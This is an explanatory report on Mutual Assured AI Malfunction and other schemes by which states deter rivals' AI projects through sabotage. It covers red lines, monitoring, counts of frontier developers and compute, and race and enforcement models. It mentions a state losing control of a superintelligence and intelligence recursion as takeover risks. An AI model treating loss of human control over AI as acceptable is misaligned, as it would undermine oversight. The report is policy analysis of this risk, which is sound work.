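# Deterring dangerous AI development when there are many developers

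## What is deterrence of AI development, and whom was it designed to cover?

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening harmful consequences for it. States have long used it against invasion and nuclear attack, and since 2025 security analysts have debated whether it could also restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A government that fears a rival's AI project would threaten to disrupt it. The rival, expecting disruption, would not start the project or would stop before its most dangerous stage. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Most of the debate about their proposal concerns the American and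 Chinese governments, although private companies build the leading systems.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, defines the basic terms of deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, published the essay as his view, not its own. The deterrer is the party that wants to prevent an act, and the deterred is the party that might commit it. The red line is the act that triggers a response. The threat is the deterrer's commitment to impose a penalty if the deterred crosses that line.

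Threats come in two forms. A shopkeeper who locks expensive razors in a cabinet makes theft likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial. A shopkeeper who posts a notice threatening to prosecute every thief is using deterrence by punishment, because a thief risks more than failure and can be punished even after getting away with the razors. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop a full missile attack, but each kept enough weapons safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker afterwards, which is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Red lines can also stay partly vague. The United States does not say exactly what it would do if China invaded Taiwan, though it clearly wants to prevent an invasion.

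An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Developers train the model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights. Training takes computing power, or compute, which specialists count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training such a model currently takes large data centres, which a hostile state could find and attack.

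### How MAIM would work

The case for deterrence starts from superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole access to it could design and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might eventually find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. A government that is behind therefore has reason to fear the leading project whether it succeeds or fails.

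Hendrycks and his co-authors treat even a small lead as alarming because they expect it to grow through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Thousands of AI systems doing research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. The follower fears this gap in capability more than any particular level that the leader reaches.

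The follower would respond by climbing an escalation ladder. The lower rungs are covert and include spying on the project and secretly tampering with it, for example by degrading a training run. Overt cyberattacks come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally broader hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Attacks meant to disable the AI project itself, from tampering to strikes, are called maiming attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, lists grimmer possibilities, including the assassination of leading researchers and a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the country below. He thinks each step up his list is much less likely than the one before.

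Escalating in steps gives the leader repeated chances to back down, shows that the attacker is serious, and lets the attacker see whether milder measures are enough. Ideally, the leader anticipates the escalation and negotiates limits before anyone takes the more severe steps.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence would emerge by default, even if no government adopted it as policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rival technology and preparing to disrupt it. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and a developer that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

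They then recommend that governments make the standoff safer by agreeing on the rungs of the escalation ladder, talking regularly about red lines, and developing ways to inspect each other's data centres. They also recommend that governments not harden AI projects against sabotage where a rival could see this as a drastic escalation. Delaney calls the description "descriptive MAIM" and the recommendation "normative MAIM". A reader could accept that states will sabotage each other and still think this is a bad basis for policy.

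Under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival's project is complete, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. He argues that peace then depended on first strikes being futile, whereas MAIM institutionalises them.

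A game model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show what is at stake in this difference. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction the attacker suffers if it does not, and I is a fixed cost paid either way. Leave I aside for a moment. If the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must exceed D; if the chance is one in ten, it must exceed nine times D. Secure retaliatory forces push π towards zero, so the required prize grows without limit and both sides wait.

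In the model, a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, has no equivalent brake. The model assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, leaving the loser no means to retaliate, and that a winner who fails to control its system ruins both. Under these assumptions, waiting is no longer safe. MAIM is meant to apply the brake earlier, while the leader's project can still be attacked. This works only if the follower can see the project, judge it correctly and stop it in time.

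### Seven conditions for successful deterrence

Abecassis turns general deterrence theory, including Mazarr's earlier *Understanding Deterrence*, into a checklist. Deterrence works, on this account, when all of the following hold:

1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
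4. The deterrer's capability is credible, meaning that the other side believes it has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The deterrer's will is credible: the other side believes it would act despite the costs to itself.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain from the unwanted action.
7. The deterred party responds sufficiently to costs and benefits, though it need not be perfectly rational.

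An invasion of Taiwan meets the conditions on red lines fairly easily, since nobody could mistake a large amphibious assault for something else. In MIRI's analysis, MAIM has trouble meeting those conditions and some later ones on the list.

### Can anyone draw the line?

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated research. Abecassis considers this about as late as a line could be drawn. It would permit autonomous software development, and a developer that crossed it might soon have a decisive cyberweapon. The breakout time, the time a developer needs to get from permitted activity to a dangerous capability, could be too short for a rival to notice and respond.

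AI research also becomes automated gradually, as each generation of models speeds up its developers' work a little more. This invites what strategists call salami slicing, an advance in steps too small for any one to seem to justify an attack. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible is awkward too, because a company that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, whether or not it wanted one. The company can then improve the model considerably after training, in ways it did not foresee.

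AI researchers have run into the same problem. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. One participant pointed out that the more concrete a line becomes, the less closely it follows the abstract risk behind it. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

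Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the passage from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for rivals to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without stating how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Courts also apply imprecise words like "reasonable" every day. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and holds back somewhat as a result.

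These examples show that a threshold can be vague, but they are less helpful on whether anyone would notice when it is crossed. A blackout or an aircraft in foreign airspace is easy to see, and the two sides can then argue about whether it was serious enough. With AI, the event itself is uncertain because an outsider may not know how much of a laboratory's research its models are doing, and that is harder to live with than vagueness about the response.

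Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute that frontier training requires, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room to move closer to this position later. They acknowledge that a line at recursion may turn out to be too late and that better monitoring could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. The two camps still disagree about whether states should forestall advanced AI altogether or only the most dangerous ways of developing it.

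### Seeing the project and stopping it

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats visibility as MAIM's central weakness. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. A state monitoring China might see it stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and launch a needless attack. Or it might count chips and data centres but miss a new algorithm that makes them far more productive. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model developed at much lower cost than its American counterparts, senior US policymakers said they were surprised. Spying more intensively also increases the risk of theft, because an agent placed to monitor a project is well placed to steal from it.

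Inspections would help, and MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular, because without inspections the deterrer wouldn't know when to carry out its threat, so the threat wouldn't work. The deterrer could instead threaten projects that are not clearly dangerous, or assets unrelated to AI, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

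Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into verification. This fairly answers critics who blame MAIM for the danger. It is a weaker answer to the circularity problem, because espionage would have to be good enough at the start to make threats credible.

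Sabotage must also work. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference, and they can restore a copy saved before the damage. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises he draws on, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both projects continued at a slower pace. He admits the sample is limited. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

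An attacker would risk retaliation. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, notes that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might hesitate to sabotage an American project even if it could. The article also lists seven features that made MAD effective and finds four of them missing from MAIM: a clear red line, visibility, attribution (establishing who carried out an act) and a shared understanding of the rules. It treats the other three as uncertain, which are a retaliatory capability that survives attack, confidence that a strike will succeed, and control over the weapons.

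Part of this list no longer applies if one accepts that MAIM is pre-emptive. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state which disrupts a project before completion does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. Their reply does not reduce the doubts about visibility or about whether an attack would succeed.

An earlier RAND commentary by Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a further difficulty. A government loses its superintelligence programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers a successful attack. If the two outcomes are roughly equally bad, defiance has little downside and some chance of an enormous gain. Abecassis similarly concludes from his sixth condition that sabotage is a weak threat if it only delays a project and the target state thinks its survival depends on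 winning. Making the threat strong enough would require adding punishment, which would greatly increase the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond with a more modest claim, that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It can make the riskiest methods more expensive and force a determined state to divert resources into protecting its project. A state that hardens its data centres and refuses all talks also reveals its intentions, so others can plan accordingly.

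RAND's strategists interpret the same behaviour in nearly the opposite way. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to pre-empt each other, and recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that a first strike would be pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise hope to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Unless governments agree on which doctrine applies, they could disagree about whether a protected data centre is reassuring or alarming.

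### Delaney's estimate for the two-state case

Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three steps and gives each a probability. In his analysis, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Step | Probability | Main grounds | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into military dominance | Nuclear arsenals may be hard to neutralise even for a superintelligence; influential people in China doubt that current methods lead there |
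| Given that expectation, China attacks and delays US AI development by at least six months | about 60% | States take great risks to protect their sovereignty | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by following or stealing |
| Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | The US public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Hawks may prevail; Washington may think China is bluffing |

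Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The three inputs are one analyst's judgements. Adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to about 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%.

Delaney presents 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. As he words it, however, his second step already includes such a delay, and the chance of the first two steps together is 42%. The 25% is the chance that both happen and the United States also gives way. Neither figure clearly covers the best case, in which Washington expects attacks and never races, so China never needs to strike. Delaney mentions that possibility, but it would count as a failure under the wording of his second step. His number is best read as a rough sign that an informed analyst thinks MAIM more likely to fail than to succeed, even with only two states to consider.

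### Who counts as an actor

Abecassis takes the American and Chinese governments as the parties, each deterring the other, and sets aside cases in which a third party does the deterring. Wildeford and Delaney note that the original proposal refers to rival countries in general, but they use the same pair to make the argument easier to follow. When another country appears, it is usually Russia. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that states with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Even the discussions that include Russia assume that governments make the decisions.

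Delaney explicitly models the United States and China as unified actors that make coherent decisions. He calls this somewhat accurate for China but concedes that in the United States, many independent companies make key decisions about AI development. He keeps the simplification because the US government would probably take a more active role if China began its attacks.

This defence has a timing problem, because deterrence has to influence whoever is making decisions before the first attack, and by Delaney's own account many of those people are company executives. The government becomes the model's unified actor only after China has started to carry out its threat, when deterrence has already at least partly failed. Washington could step in sooner, in response to a warning, but MIRI's essay gives a reason to doubt that it would. A government may let its firms keep pursuing superintelligence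 because it fears that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. Beijing could easily take such inaction for a national strategy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does look beyond governments, but it treats states and malicious actors differently. States are to limit dangerous development at home and deter it abroad by threatening to sabotage their rivals' projects. For terrorists and other malicious actors, the aim is to keep the means out of their hands, chiefly through strict controls on advanced chips and on access to powerful AI. The division is sensible as far as it goes. A group with no large AI project has nothing to sabotage and may not care about threats, but it still needs chips or somebody else's model. Mazarr thinks this second part of the problem deserves more weight. He expects the dangers to come as a series of separate incidents, few of them the deliberate work of great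 powers, and American and Chinese strikes on each other's data centres would do nothing to prevent those.

Private frontier developers fit neither half of the scheme well. They are not states, and governments cannot sensibly deny them chips, because they are the chip industry's most important customers and the source of the capability that governments hope to benefit from. MAIM can deter them only through the host state, which is the state with legal authority over the developer or the data centre it uses. A Chinese threat against an American company's project therefore works only if the US government takes it seriously and is able and willing to make the company stop.

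## How many developers would a regime have to cover today?

A regime's workload depends on how many developers there are and how many states host them. In late 2026, the count ranges from three firms in one country to an unknown number of people with copies of capable models.

| What is counted | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the frontier | 3, or up to 5 on a looser definition | November 2026 |
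| Firms behind them with competitive models | about 10 to 15 | November 2026 |
| States with authority over these firms | 1 for the frontier, 2 with the followers, a few more with Europe and the Gulf | November 2026 |
| Owners of enough compute to train a frontier model | at least 7, perhaps a dozen | end of 2025 |
| Holders of capable weights | unknown; one public site offers over 200,000 text models | July 2025 |

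### Firms at the frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine sets of tasks in office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and the two companies held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each had a model that scored 32. No European developer, including France's Mistral, had the best score on any of the nine sets.

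All three American leaders then released new flagships between 9 and 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, according to PYMNTS' *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor, at about 62. Google's gap to the leader narrowed from eight points in October to five.

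Meta has a claim to be the fourth. Its Muse Wonder model tied for third place in the last week of November on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists only Google, Meta and Anthropic models in that week's top ten, with none from OpenAI. User preference is a poor guide to dangerous capability, but OpenAI's absence shows how much the list of leading developers depends on the test. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, would be the fifth, more because of its computing power than its recent models.

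A new test can also move a firm out of the leading group without any change in its models. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, but by 12 on version 5, which takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or hidden answers. In July, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model on cyber tasks, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Both results can be right, but the second matters more for a regime concerned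 with dangerous capabilities.

### Firms a few months behind

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, give outsiders a good way to measure how far followers trail the leader. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, took the best open model and found the most recent date when the world's leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

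Epoch's test is lenient. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

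Cyber capability is closer to what a deterrence regime would worry about. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and the simulations lacked active defenders. It also cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

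Later and broader measurements fall in the upper part of this range. Epoch AI's publications page *Open-weight models* gives a lag in cyber capabilities of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier across five subject areas. The estimates cover different models and use different tests, so they do not establish that the gap is widening. They support a range of roughly 4 to 8 months for the strongest open models.

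Many more firms have usable models that trail the leaders. The mid-November edition of IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows seven Chinese developers with models in Arena's top thirty for front-end coding: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi, Tencent and Z.ai. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* reported that SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, covered eleven Chinese developers the same month. Those eleven included all of the Arena developers except Baidu, so the two lists together contain twelve. Adding Meta, SpaceXAI and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab gives ten to fifteen followers.

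That range counts firms with competitive products, and many are probably more than eight months behind. On SuperCLUE, Moonshot scored 61, while Xiaomi's better model scored only 36. But CAISI noted in its November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier.

### Host states

An agreement between the United States and China would cover almost every leading developer today. The United States has legal authority over every firm at the frontier, even on the looser count of five, and China has authority over nearly all of the followers. Among other states, France has Mistral, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosts American-owned data centres and a planned or existing site for Stargate, the computing programme that OpenAI leads. Data centres abroad make it harder to count the states a regime would need, because one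 state can have authority over the developer and another over the building.

### Owners of compute

Analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

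| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, world capacity exceeded 15 million in January 2026, so the five used very roughly two-fifths of it.

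Training a model on the scale of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would take roughly 145,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. This assumes that the training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Developers also use a lot of computing power for experiments before the final run, so the full requirement is larger, and newer models may need more still.

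Few companies own hardware on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave bring the list of large American owners to seven. Researchers interviewed for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, in the news outlet Transformer, put the worldwide number at around a dozen, even if a developer combined several sites. The total is uncertain because Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of compute to unnamed "Other" owners.

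The companies that own AI hardware are often not the ones that use it to develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. SpaceX develops its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it. A regime that could obtain information from the dozen owners would therefore learn about many developers that rent from them.

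The sites are few and large. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimated the resources of eleven frontier data centres in the United States and China, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes two of them. Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and Oracle run, draws 295 megawatts. If Rainier's processors are comparable to H100s, it has about three times the capacity required in the Grok 4 example.

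### Holders of capable weights

Nobody keeps a register of people who have copied a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, offered more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Many of these models are small or adapted from one another, and any number of people can hold copies of one model. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. AISI points out that people can redistribute copies and run them on private systems that no one monitors, so the developer cannot recall them.

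The models these people hold are well short of the frontier. On the October index, the best models with released weights scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. None of the November flagships, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, came with weights. The number of holders still grows with every release that includes weights.

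### How the counts grow

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, model designs and data, reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes

t = ln 10 / ln r

years. With r = 3 this is about 2.1 years, and with r = 6 about 1.3. In the Grok 4 example, the requirement would fall from 145,000 chips to 14,500 over that time, and to 1,450 after twice as long. Thousands of organisations might eventually be able to afford what only a dozen companies can do today.

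The rate at which the training compute needed for a given capability falls is hard to estimate. Epoch's figures allow a simple comparison between GPT-4, from March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵. A somewhat better model therefore needed about six times less compute after 21 months, which is a reduction of about 2.8 times a year.

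A second comparison gives an absurdly high rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, with about one-eleventh of the estimated training compute. Taken literally, this would mean that the compute needed for a given score falls more than a hundredfold a year. But Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and companies differ in how efficiently they train. A company that is behind can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs or tune it to public tests. Comparisons of single models therefore cannot settle the rate, and whether compute needs fall threefold or sixfold a year changes the date of a tenfold fall by almost ten months.

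Running a finished model is easier than training one. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. So individuals can get access to a capability long before they could afford to train a model that has it.

### What keeps the frontier small

The leaders benefit from better algorithms too, and they apply them to much more hardware. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that pace, it would grow about eighteenfold in the 2.1 years that a follower would wait, at r = 3, to train today's frontier model with a tenth of the compute. By then, the frontier would have moved far beyond that model.

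Capital is the most obvious barrier to keeping up. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without owning much hardware by renting it, which spreads the cost over time, but almost no one can afford the sums involved. Power is another constraint. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Experts cited by Transformer expect a single frontier training run to require five gigawatts by 2030. Spreading a run over several sites makes it easier to find enough power, but the developer still needs the money and the chips.

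Chip supply could eventually slow even the leading developers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total compute because other users hold so much of it. Once the top laboratories take a much larger share, their growth will depend on total production, and investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The leaders' hardware advantage might then stop growing, which would give well-funded followers a better chance of joining them.

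Skilled staff are also scarce, but this barrier is easier to overcome because people change employers. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer, and by late November 2026 one of its models was in Arena's top thirty for front-end coding. A few experienced people can evidently build a competitive model quickly, though matching the leaders' computing power is harder.

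### Which count matters for which danger

For misuse, the spread of a fixed capability matters most. A model that can help someone attack a hospital network can still do so after a better model appears. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, the open model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. To prevent such misuse, a regime would have to cover everyone who can obtain and run the weights, which is far too many to threaten individually. The lag gives defenders some months to prepare with the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

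A bid for dominance depends on being ahead of rivals. A firm that reaches the 2026 frontier in 2028 gains little power over rivals that have moved on, so a regime meant to deter such bids would need to cover only the handful of firms able to lead at a given time. This is the strongest reason to think the regime could stay small even as AI spreads widely.

An intelligence recursion makes the separation less clear. It may require a fixed level of capability, which followers would reach after the leader. Much then depends on how long it takes to get from there to superintelligence, for which Hendrycks and Khoja give a range of months to years. If it took three months, a follower six months behind would be too late to compete. If it took two years, several of the ten to fifteen followers might begin their own recursions before the leader finished, although they would probably progress more slowly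 because they have less compute. A rival would have to detect and stop each of these projects separately, and each would give a developer another chance to lose control.

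## How does the number of actors change whether deterrence works?

The number of actors can grow as more developers come within reach of a dangerous capability, or as more governments become willing and able to attack a project they fear. Models of crime, cyber conflict and technology races suggest that additional developers mostly make deterrence harder, while additional governments can strengthen or weaken it.

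### More chances of a breach

Suppose each developer has a probability p of crossing the red line in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of n developers crosses it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2%, the annual risk is 4% for two developers, 21.5% for twelve and 87% for a hundred. Over ten years, the risk is 33% for two developers and 91% for twelve. To keep the annual risk from twelve developers as low as the risk from two, a regime would have to cut p to about 0.34%, roughly a sixth of 2%.

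The assumption that developers act independently is a strong one. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and watch each other closely, so a breakthrough or an unpunished violation could tempt many of them to break the rule at once. In the extreme case, the annual chance of a breach would be only 2%, but every breach would involve all twelve developers.

In a milder and more realistic case, p is 1% in nine years out of ten and 11% in the tenth, so the average is still 2%. The chance of at least one breach among twelve developers falls from 21.5% to about 18%, but the chance of four or more in the same year rises about fiftyfold, from 0.007% to 0.35%. Correlation therefore makes years without a breach more common, but it also makes it more likely that several developers will breach in the same year.

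Developers can also breach a red line with good intentions, in a way that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each imperfectly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. If each acts whenever its own estimate is favourable, the most optimistic actor decides for all of them, and that actor's estimate is likely to be badly wrong.

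Suppose that starting an intelligence recursion would do 1 unit of net harm, and that developers make independent estimates that follow a bell curve centered on the truth, with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that starting one would be beneficial. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 29% with two developers and 87% with twelve. To bring the group's risk back to 16%, each of the twelve would have to wait until it estimated a net benefit of more than about 1.2 units, rather than more than zero. The threat of sabotage might make a developer that expects a benefit hesitate, but one convinced that its project will save lives may be harder to deter than one that wants to get rich.

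Competition can also push p up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model n teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The parameter e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team is equally happy if a rival wins safely; at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

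s = μ / (ne)

up to the maximum of 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take no risks at all. Three teams accept a 33% chance of disaster, and twelve accept 83%. Cutting safety by a given amount improves a team's chance of winning equally however many rivals it has. What the team puts at risk is its existing chance of winning, 1/n, and this shrinks as the field grows.

In the model, adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than safety in deciding the winner. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress, which is a problem for a regime that depends on openness. The model measures the temptation to take risks that a deterrer's threat would have to outweigh, but it does not include any threats.

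### When the deterrer can respond to only a few

A deterrer might be able to stop one project but not eight. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009), a study of law enforcement, analyses how scarce punishment affects potential offenders' behaviour. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) explains the idea using the example of a classroom. A teacher with one unruly pupil can give him her full attention, and the others learn from his example. If everyone misbehaves, she is too busy to deal with most of them. The same teacher and children could end up in either situation because of chance events at the start of the lesson.

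Now suppose eight developers can each gain 4 by crossing a red line, and a developer hit by a maiming attack loses 10. The deterrer has time for three attacks and picks its targets at random from the developers that have crossed.

| Developers that cross | Chance of attack for each | Expected loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 10 | −6 |
| 4 | 75% | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 5 | −1 |
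| 7 | 43% | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 37.5% | 3.75 | +0.25 |

If everyone else complies, a lone violator is 6 worse off, so universal compliance is stable. If all the others violate, the eighth developer gains slightly by joining them, so universal violation is stable too. Only the developers' expectations about each other differ between the two outcomes; the developers and the deterrer are otherwise the same.

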